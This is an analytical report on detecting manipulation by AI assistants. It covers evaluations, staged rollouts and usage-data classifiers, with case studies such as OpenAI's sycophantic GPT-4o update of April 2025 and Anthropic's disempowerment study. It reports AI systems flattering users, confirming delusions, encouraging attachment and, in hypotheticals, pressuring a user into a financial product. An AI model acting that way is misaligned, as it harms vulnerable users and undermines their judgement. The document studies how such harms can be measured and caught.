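To manipulate someone through such a signal, a system would need a complete loop. It would have to get a usable reading while the person went about their day, infer a state that affected their decisions, respond in a way that exploited it, and learn from the result. Researchers have built loops for other purposes, such as adjusting a task when someone's attention drops. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, a review of this work, reports real-time accuracies of about 82% to 96%. The best results came from laboratory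 EEG with gel electrodes and at least 32 channels. No study repeated its method on consumer hardware or examined whether a system would keep working across sessions, users and settings.

None of these sources documents a product using neural data to manipulate anyone. The claim that a product could do so is still speculation, and such manipulation would require considerably better devices than those on sale.

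### Systems that change after the test

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) raises this concern about continual learning, in which a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, keep changing as people use it. For example, people who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from whatever satisfies its users may gradually learn to give way whenever someone objects. It would then behave differently from the model that passed the test. Testing it continuously might not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests too.

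The article, published in January 2026, describes this as a future problem and says that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. But memory is already common. It doesn't change the weights, so a provider can delete a harmful memory much more easily than a harmful habit in the weights. However, a test suite that starts every conversation with an empty memory tests only how the assistant behaves with a new user.

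### How far better tests can go

Developers can close some of these gaps before release by adapting existing test suites, although the suites described here don't measure manipulation. VoxSafeBench keeps the words fixed while changing the voice. *ParaS2S* (2025) scores the style of the model's own speech as well as its content. A suite would need to do this to catch an assistant that sounds urgent when its words are calm. For glasses, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives models video from the wearer's viewpoint with a written or spoken question, and checks whether they understand what the wearer is about to do and how harmful it would be.

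Simulated users can now speak and interrupt. In *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator for practical tasks, the simulated user may cut the assistant off with a "No". Such simulators can help test inputs that depend on the system's last reply, but only if they react as people would. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), simulated participants changed their attitudes more than real ones did after the same kind of conversation. A simulator that overreacts to arguments in text may be no more realistic in how it reacts to a tender voice.

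Laboratory studies with real people avoid this problem, and they can last longer than one session. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with some participants, had survey information about others, and had no personal information about the rest. How close participants felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A single-session test would have missed that change, though five days is still a short time.

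Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted them by 0.36 in another group. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the hidden version's effect.

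This is good evidence that small influences don't always add up, and it suggests that one-off persuasion tests can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. Part of the explanation is that openings for persuasion were rare. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage discussion of economics. An always-on device could create more openings by speaking first. But in this experiment, the third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, and were no more persuaded.

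The experiment covered one political issue. The chatbot had a fixed instruction to mention it briefly, and didn't try different approaches on each person and keep the ones that worked. Better audio tests, simulators and trials therefore leave one large gap, because they don't cover an assistant that adapts to the same person over many months, perhaps learning how their voice changes just before they agree to something. A developer could test for this in a year-long trial, but the model would probably be out of date by the end.

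## Does releasing in stages catch what the tests miss?

Staged release can catch a harm that the tests missed, but only if the provider measures that harm and keeps each stage going long enough for it to appear. OpenAI didn't measure the harm from its April 2025 update of GPT‑4o. A small trial among users looked good because people liked the new version, which was what the trial measured.

### How a staged rollout runs

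Software companies used staged rollouts before chatbots became popular, largely to catch crashes and other faults. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system for doing this at Uber. The new feature sits behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off for each user. The engineer chooses who will eventually get it and how large a decline should set off an alarm, for example 2%. In their example the rollout takes five days:

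| Day | Users with the feature | Control group | Users outside the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The system keeps comparing the first two groups on measures such as the share of sessions that end in a crash. An ordinary significance test assumes that somebody looks at the data once, so checking every hour would produce many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence to allow for the repeated checks. They also correct for one person producing many sessions. A chatbot comparison needs the same correction, because fifty conversations with one lonely user are evidence about only one person.

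If the feature makes things significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and either they or the system can switch it off, which returns everyone to the old version. Otherwise the rollout stays where it is or moves to the next stage, depending on the schedule, the amount of data or the estimated risk.

The automatic stop works because crashes are easy to count and nobody wants them, but there is no agreed event to count for manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three risk tiers for cyberattacks but none for harmful manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as exploratory. The framework is mostly concerned with influence operations and election interference, not with an assistant that pressures its own user. Without a threshold, someone has to decide whether a worrying sign is bad enough to halt a release, usually while other signs look good.

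The control group also disappears on day five. The provider would then have no comparison group for detecting a harm that takes months to develop, unless it kept a holdback group of randomly chosen users who went without the feature for longer.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

GPT‑4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they produced a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

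OpenAI had reviewed the model in four ways before releasing it:

- **Offline tests** on fixed sets of prompts, covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests**, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, had mixed reactions. Some said it "felt" slightly off.
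- **A small A/B test** gave the new version to some users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back every day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway because it had done well with users, and later described that decision as the wrong call.

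The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a quick, partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

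The trial failed because OpenAI was counting approval, and a thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone, not that it did them any good. The trial's small size wasn't the cause, because flattery was so common in the new version that even a modest group of users must have met it many times. With a larger trial and the same measures, OpenAI would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the decision came naturally to researchers, who trust measurements over gut feeling. He argues that with so many good scores, it was easy to forget that they were incomplete.

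The public noticed within days, perhaps partly because users could compare the responses they got. Someone whose business plan gets a glowing review can't tell from it that the assistant praises everyone's plans. After the full release, users went looking for the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told it had potential. It's also possible that the A/B test correctly showed that the average user enjoyed the new version, and that a vocal minority saw what was wrong with it.

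When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March that may also have been too sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were. GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose those gains. A trial that compares HH with GG shows only what HH made worse. If every update is slightly more flattering than the last, each may pass its own trial while the product becomes much more flattering over time. Keeping a holdback group on a much older version would reveal the change, but those users would miss the improvements.

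### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B tests, sometimes run an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI has kept at least part of this promise. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT‑5, released in August 2025, scored 0.052 for sycophancy on fixed prompts, compared with 0.145 for GPT‑4o (lower is better). In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT‑4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures are preliminary, but measuring the harm itself among real users addresses the main fault of the April trial. OpenAI said emotional dependence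 was harder to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. That October, the company introduced separate test sets for emotional reliance and mental health.

It is less clear that a personality problem can now stop a launch. On real recordings, the voice model GPT‑Live scored 0.82 for avoiding emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for Advanced Voice Mode, a drop that OpenAI says was not statistically significant. On synthetic speech, OpenAI reports that the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. Releasing the model on those results was defensible, but the worse score came from the more realistic test. The real recordings included longer and more ambiguous conversations, and OpenAI itself warns that good results on synthetic speech may not carry over to real use.

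OpenAI also found that people strongly preferred GPT‑Live to its predecessor in conversations of five to ten minutes. This result again measures approval, and the conversations were much too short for anyone to become dependent. OpenAI began rolling the model out to users worldwide on the day it was announced. In the announcement, it described monitoring for emotional reliance after launch but no stage at which it would wait for the results.

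Staging has worked better inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited use by staff had exposed failures that existing tests missed in a model built for long tasks. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats internal deployment as a separate phase between research and public release. The failures found by staff were unwanted actions by an AI agent, though, which are probably easier to spot than a gradual change in someone's judgement. Staff at an AI company are also unlikely to resemble the users most at risk from a persuasive voice.

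### The rollout of Advanced Voice Mode in 2024

Advanced Voice Mode went through stages even before its release. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes how more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions between March and June 2024. Ten people began with single exchanges on an early model, and by the fourth phase 65 people were holding live conversations through the phone app. Testers found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI built a classifier that cuts off any voice the company hasn't approved.

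OpenAI also turned its written tests into speech, but it usually scored only the words of the reply. It acknowledged that synthetic test voices might not capture the intonation, background noise and crosstalk of real use. In a separate experiment on political persuasion with more than 3,800 people, conversations with the voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. Little of the effect remained a week later. OpenAI rated the voice model's persuasiveness as low risk.

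Some early users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless in themselves but wanted to study the effects over longer periods and in more varied groups.

OpenAI began the public release at the end of July with a small number of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and hoped to include all Plus subscribers by the fall, Axios (2024) reported. The company planned to "expand based on what we learn," according to Digital Trends (2024). For this first release, it instructed the model not to sing, mainly to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

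That fall, OpenAI and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed up on attachment by analysing survey responses from more than 4,000 users and running a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI had planned to give the feature to every Plus subscriber that same fall, so the study came too late to guide the first steps of the rollout.

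### How many people a small first group protects

The number of people harmed before a provider stops a release is the number of users exposed, times the weekly rate of harm, times the weeks until the stop. Suppose a new voice feature persuades one user in 10,000 each week to make a financial decision that harms them, and the provider takes six weeks to discover this and stop the release. If 10 million people have the feature, 6,000 are harmed (10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 6), compared with 60 if 1% of them have it.

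This assumes that the company needs six weeks in both cases, which is often wrong. If it instead acts once it has seen 60 cases, it needs about ten hours with 10 million users, at 1,000 cases a week, and six weeks with 100,000 users, at ten a week. Either way, 60 people come to harm, and the smaller group only makes the company slower to learn about the problem.

Staging reduces the number of people harmed when there is a delay between the harm and the company's response. Let *N* be the number of users exposed, *r* the weekly rate of harm, *k* the number of cases needed for an alarm and *d* the delay in weeks. The alarm comes after *d* + *k*/(*Nr*) weeks. With *Nr* new cases each week, the total harmed by then is *Nrd* + *k*. Releasing to a smaller group reduces *Nrd* but leaves *k* unchanged.

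| When a case becomes visible | Users exposed | Time to the alarm | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 million | About 10 hours | 60 |
| At once | 100,000 | 6 weeks | 60 |
| After six weeks | 10 million | Just over 6 weeks | 6,060 |
| After six weeks | 100,000 | 12 weeks | 120 |

Manipulation will often belong in the lower half of the table. A saver persuaded by a warm voice to buy a risky fund may not regret it until the fund falls. To catch harm this slow, the first group has to stay small for 12 weeks. On Uber's five-day schedule, all 10 million users would have the feature before the first case became visible, and about 6,000 people would be harmed before the alarm, almost as many as with no stages.

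The delay also includes the time a company takes to decide to withdraw the product and do so. The GPT‑4o episode lasted about three and a half days by Lambert's count, although the flattery was visible from the start. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of its weekly users for those days, it would have exposed up to about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million.

These estimates are optimistic, because most people who come to harm don't report it. If one in ten did, 60 reports would mean 600 people harmed even with no delay, and it would take 60 weeks to get that many reports from the group of 100,000. Some people would also have made bad decisions without the feature, so the provider needs a control group. It also needs to calculate statistical power beforehand to check that the stage is large and long enough.

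### Early users and their consent

A staged release may also miss problems because the first users differ from later ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that a trial in a couple of cities can miss problems that appear when a feature reaches the rest. The first users of Advanced Voice Mode all paid $20 a month, and VentureBeat reported that it was unclear how OpenAI had picked them. OpenAI (2026) says it released GPT‑6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026. Use in an office is more likely to reveal coding errors than emotional dependence.

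Suppose the feature in the example harms only isolated people, one in 500 of them each week, and these people make up 5% of all users but 1% of the early group. The weekly rate of harm is still one in 10,000 across all users, but it is one in 50,000 in the early group. The group of 100,000 then produces two cases a week instead of ten, so the company needs 30 weeks to see 60 cases. Its estimate of the risk to users as a whole will also be five times too low.

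Choosing the early group at random from all users would solve this, but it makes consent harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus* reported that OpenAI notified the people it had chosen by email and in the app, so they at least knew they had a new feature and could choose not to use it. OpenAI didn't announce even the full release of the GPT‑4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and in its account it doesn't mention telling the people in the A/B test.

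A company arguably needs no special permission for such tests, because it could give the new version to everybody tomorrow without asking, and a trial exposes fewer people. I find this convincing for a change to a button's colour, but much less so once the company has a particular reason to expect harm.

Before OpenAI released HH, its own testers objected to how the model treated people. Unlike HH's users, participants in the company's persuasion experiment had joined a study, and at the end they heard recordings that argued for the other side.

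Asking for consent can bias a trial's results. Volunteers differ from other users, and people who know that a trial is about emotional reliance may watch themselves more carefully. OpenAI's promised alpha phase would have the first problem, since it relies on users who want to give feedback. A provider could reduce the second by asking people in advance whether they will accept unannounced trials, choosing at random among those who agree, and telling them afterwards what it measured.

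People who talk to a voice every day should also know that the provider may take it away. When GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o, some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Withdrawing a product that has made people dependent may be the right decision, but it can still hurt the people it is meant to protect.

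## What can usage data show about manipulation?

Usage data can show how often warning signs appear in conversations, in which subjects they appear, and whether they are becoming more common. Usage data alone can't show that a system manipulated anyone. The largest published studies measured emotional conversation, signs of distress, and responses that could lead to harm. Readers can easily mistake any of these measures for a rate of manipulation.

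No team of people could read millions of conversations, so companies use classifiers, automatic systems that label whether a text has a given feature. The result is usually a prevalence, the share of conversations, messages or users in which the feature occurs.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT studied attachment to ChatGPT, partly by analysing real conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 classifiers, each a question for a language model to answer. Five broad questions covered loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. The other 20 covered specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling somebody "honey", and were used only after a yes to a related broad question. Because most conversations contain little emotion, the main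 analysis needed only about 36 million classifications for more than 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 each instead of 25.

In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. The researchers infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. In the 28-day trial, which assigned voice at random, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more cues. The model's ability to hear the user can't explain the gap either, because the cues were slightly more common in the older Standard Voice Mode, where the language model received only a transcript, than in Advanced Voice Mode.

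The main analysis covered only Advanced Voice Mode. It compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The classifiers used English transcripts of both sides of the conversation, so this very large study of emotional conversation by voice did not measure how anybody sounded.

Its most useful finding is that the cues were spread unevenly across users. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all, but a few triggered it in more than half. An average across all users would hide these few, who may be the people a provider most needs to find.

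Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 people who spoke mainly English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with emotional cues, so the classifiers seem to detect something that users recognise in themselves. But considering an assistant a friend doesn't mean that it has bypassed the user's reasoning.

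### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three groups of users. The company calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
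| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts as well as explicit plans.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with suicidal intent and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the figures would overstate the total. OpenAI also accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases.

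These estimates describe users' state but don't show what caused it. Someone may open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. The attachment category comes closest to manipulation, since it covers people who seem attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Even in these cases, the assistant may have encouraged the attachment, tried to discourage it or played no part.

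OpenAI separately scored the model's responses and estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses to emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. This estimate is more relevant to the system's conduct, but it depends on what counts as satisfactory. Clinicians judging whether responses to sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within a year to show whether the harms had become less common. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better test results but no new prevalence estimates. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time after a conversation raises a serious concern. The notes are meant to catch warning signs that can be missed when each conversation is read separately.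 Slow manipulation can be missed in the same way, but the notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

Usage data can also help before a release. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took users' conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last response. Classifiers then labelled the rewritten responses, and OpenAI used the labels to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT‑5.5's responses might break its harassment policy. The company could use the same method to look for manipulation in real users' conversations, which would help with the problem of unrealistic test scenarios. However, it would miss tactics that build up over several turns, because only the last response is new. OpenAI also admits that these estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

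Trends are even harder to follow when the measuring tools keep changing. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI says it keeps monitoring its safety categories after launch, but that readers generally shouldn't compare test scores across its older reports because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions in Claude

Anthropic's largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks for something closer to manipulation. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", which happens when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

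The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four things that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.
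3. Opus 4.5 summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading users' conversations.

Belief distortion counts as mild if the assistant fails to correct a mistaken statistic, moderate if it endorses a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Severe belief distortion occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe distortions of value judgements and of actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

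The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but one figure is a share of conversations and the other a share of users. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations a week, and a classifier flags one person. That is 0.1% of users, but the share of conversations flagged could be from 0.005%, if it flags one of that person's conversations, to 0.1%, if it flags all 20.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture. (The rates here are much higher than 0.076% because they include moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion.) In software development, which accounted for around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. A company whose customers mostly write code could therefore report a low average even if its assistant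 gave very bad advice about marriage.

A later study found a similar pattern for sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked for guidance on a personal decision in roughly 6% of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training scenarios, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. Anthropic can't say how much of this drop came from the new scenarios, because so many other things change between models.

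### How accurate are the Claude ratings?

Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier's ratings with human labels, and more than 95% were within one severity level of the human label. This result is weaker than it sounds because there are only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human label except "severe". The first-stage filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so it lost about one in ten of them.

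In the part of their study about authority, Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treated Claude as a master or guru. Their classifier also mistakenly picked up users who wanted Claude to call *them* master, which was the second most common pattern in the group they examined. The researchers therefore describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the whole sample), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018% (about 270), users had done something they then recognised as contrary to their values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the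 true numbers are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so, and most of those with false beliefs still held them.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing harm in someone's life. It still relies on what users chose to tell Claude, and because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they couldn't follow a person from the advice in one conversation to its consequences in another.

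### Why did the rate rise?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They applied the same classifiers to the whole period, from late 2024 to late 2025, to keep the measure consistent. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

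Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before that, which may explain part of the increase. But a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the increase built up over several months. People were also discussing riskier subjects more often, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

The share of rated conversations that distort users' beliefs may rise because users have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or because the people who leave ratings have changed. It can also rise because the model makes fewer basic mistakes. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 in which the model got something basic wrong and 20, or 2%, that distort the user's beliefs. If a better model reduces the basic failures to 100, and users don't rate the 400 conversations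 that no longer fail, there are only 600 ratings and the same 20 conversations make up 3.3%. The share has risen by two thirds even though the assistant distorts no more beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and they couldn't have done so from their data. To isolate the effect of a new model, Anthropic would have needed to keep a comparison group of users on the old one.

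User ratings are also a poor guide to harm, because users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to conversations in general.

### Scoring the system instead of the user

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) score only the system's responses and don't try to work out what happened to the user. They argue that psychological harm depends on a person's circumstances and may develop over many conversations, so it isn't visible in a single response. The system's words are visible, and they are what a developer can most easily change. Scoring only the responses also limits how much the provider needs to examine what users wrote.

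Their detectors look for eight kinds of behaviour. In four of them, the system claims something human for itself: consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. In the others, it does one of the following:

- encourages attachment by presenting the conversation as meeting its own needs, for example by asking the user not to leave because it enjoys their company;
- presents itself as better than human relationships or a replacement for them;
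- promises to agree with the user whatever happens;
- helps the user to violate somebody else's privacy.

Detection takes two steps. A classifier that takes little compute first picks out responses that might contain one of the behaviours, with its threshold set low enough to catch at least 90% of real cases in the development data. A language model then judges only those responses. In a test against human labels, 86% of the flags from the two steps were correct (precision), and they found 76% of the real cases (recall), averaged across the behaviours. The language model alone had slightly better recall, at 78%, but its precision was only 80%, and it had to judge every response. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the first step cut the language model's work by 97.1%.

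The accuracy figures come from a small final test of fewer than 200 held-back responses, and one person provided all the human labels. Akpinar and colleagues trained the classifier on responses from 47,062 artificial conversations. They also tried the detectors on three research datasets of real conversations, but don't report using them on a Microsoft product. On excerpts from the companion app Replika, precision was about 76%, with wide uncertainty. The language model on its own flagged more than a quarter of Replika's responses for claiming to have a body, mostly because the app writes stage directions, such as a character taking the user's hand.

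In ordinary conversations, the two-step system flagged 1.5% of responses and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. This is hard to understand, because the two-step system is supposed to flag a response only when the language model agrees, and so should flag fewer. The model's judgements may vary randomly, but probably not enough to explain a difference this large.

According to the detectors, in 705 conversations from a study of people with signs of delusional thinking, once the assistant had encouraged attachment in one response, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so in the next. The other behaviours the researchers could measure also came in runs. This supports counting repeated flags within a conversation, since a single "I missed you" may mean very little. Finding out whether such runs predict harm would require information about the users. Akpinar and colleagues warn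 against treating any flag as evidence that a particular person came to harm.

### Emotional use, risk factors and manipulation

Suppose that after her divorce, a woman talks to her bank's assistant every evening. She tells it she is lonely and likes their conversations. This is emotional use, and it may be good for her. One night the assistant asks her not to go yet, saying it would miss her. That is a risk factor because it might lead her to depend on the assistant, though she might also laugh and close the app. If the assistant then says it will be hurt unless she moves her savings into the bank's new fund, it is trying to manipulate her.

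The table shows what each set of classifiers would probably do with this case and some variations on it.

| What happens | Phang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Akpinar and colleagues | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says she is lonely and asks for support | Flag | May record vulnerability, but no distortion | No flag | No |
| The assistant says it would miss her and asks her to stay | Flag | May record attachment, if she shows it | Flag | Possibly |
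| She asks it to make all her financial decisions, and it does | Flag only if she seems dependent | Flag | No flag | Not necessarily |
| It calmly invents a record of high returns | No flag | Flag only if the judge can tell that the record is false | No flag | Yes |
| It says "You could move the money today" in an urgent voice when she sounds tired | No flag | No flag | No flag | Possibly |

The classifiers would therefore flag some conversations that involve no manipulation and miss some that do. Assuming that manipulation is a fixed fraction of emotional conversations would not correct the figures, because manipulation such as the false record of returns can occur in a conversation without emotion.

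The Claude study comes closest, because manipulation could plausibly lead to false beliefs or value judgements taken from the assistant, though these also have other causes. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and fabrication was rare. Users usually asked for confirmation and then built on it. An assistant that goes along with a user's delusion can do great harm, but it isn't necessarily manipulating the user.

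Phang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with encouragement. An assistant that urges a discouraged learner to keep studying a language is influencing them emotionally, but towards a goal they chose. Another conversation could contain the same emotional cues while the assistant serves somebody else's goal.

### What a provider doesn't look for

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. As a result, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations its users were having, even though the data existed.

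Public posts can provide an outside check. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for mental health support or becoming attached to it, started to increase in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT‑4o and long before OpenAI publicly committed to addressing the issue. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 about harms from AI, then derived its categories from the posts instead of starting with a fixed list. It found kinds of harm that existing lists leave out.

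Reddit users aren't typical of chatbot users in general, and a surge of posts may be a reaction to a news story. Posts also depend on people noticing something is wrong, so they are more likely to reveal an assistant that flatters everyone than one whose influence users mistake for their own judgement.

### What the transcripts leave out

Even a perfect classifier would miss what isn't in the transcript, most importantly what the person did next. Anthropic says its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind about a decision, or whom the person would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

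Usage data also doesn't show intent. A bank's assistant might recommend the bank's own fund because it compared the alternatives honestly or because the bank instructed it to sell that fund, and the response could be the same in both cases. In the Gemini experiments described earlier, the researchers knew about the hidden goal because they had written it. A provider could look up a bank's standing instructions, but detectors like Microsoft's judge only the response.

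To detect manipulation through voice, a provider would at least need to analyse the recordings as well as the words. Microsoft's detectors can catch an assistant that says it feels sad, but not one that says goodbye in a wounded voice. Even with the recordings, the tests of audio judges showed that giving a model the sound doesn't guarantee better judgements.

Camera glasses and neural devices would leave larger gaps. Suppose an assistant in the glasses mentions a loan just after the camera has captured an unpaid bill on the kitchen table. The transcript would include the remark but not the bill. To find out whether the bill prompted the remark, the provider would need a record of what the camera saw and when. A stronger check would be to withhold the camera's signal from randomly chosen conversations and see whether the assistant mentions loans less often in them. The same experiment would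 work for a wristband or a headset. None of these studies made either check, so their figures are not evidence for or against manipulation through sensors or brain signals.

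## How can a rare harm be detected in usage data?

A provider can detect a rare harm in usage data if it samples enough conversations, knows how often its classifier raises false alarms, and corrects for checking the figures repeatedly. False alarms are usually the hardest part. When a harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100 produces about eleven wrong flags for every right one.

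### How large a sample has to be

In the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Suppose a new voice assistant causes some harm at the same rate, and a team checks 1,000 conversations chosen at random. Each conversation has a 99.924% chance of being free of the harm, so the team has about a 47% chance (0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no cases. It would need to check about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

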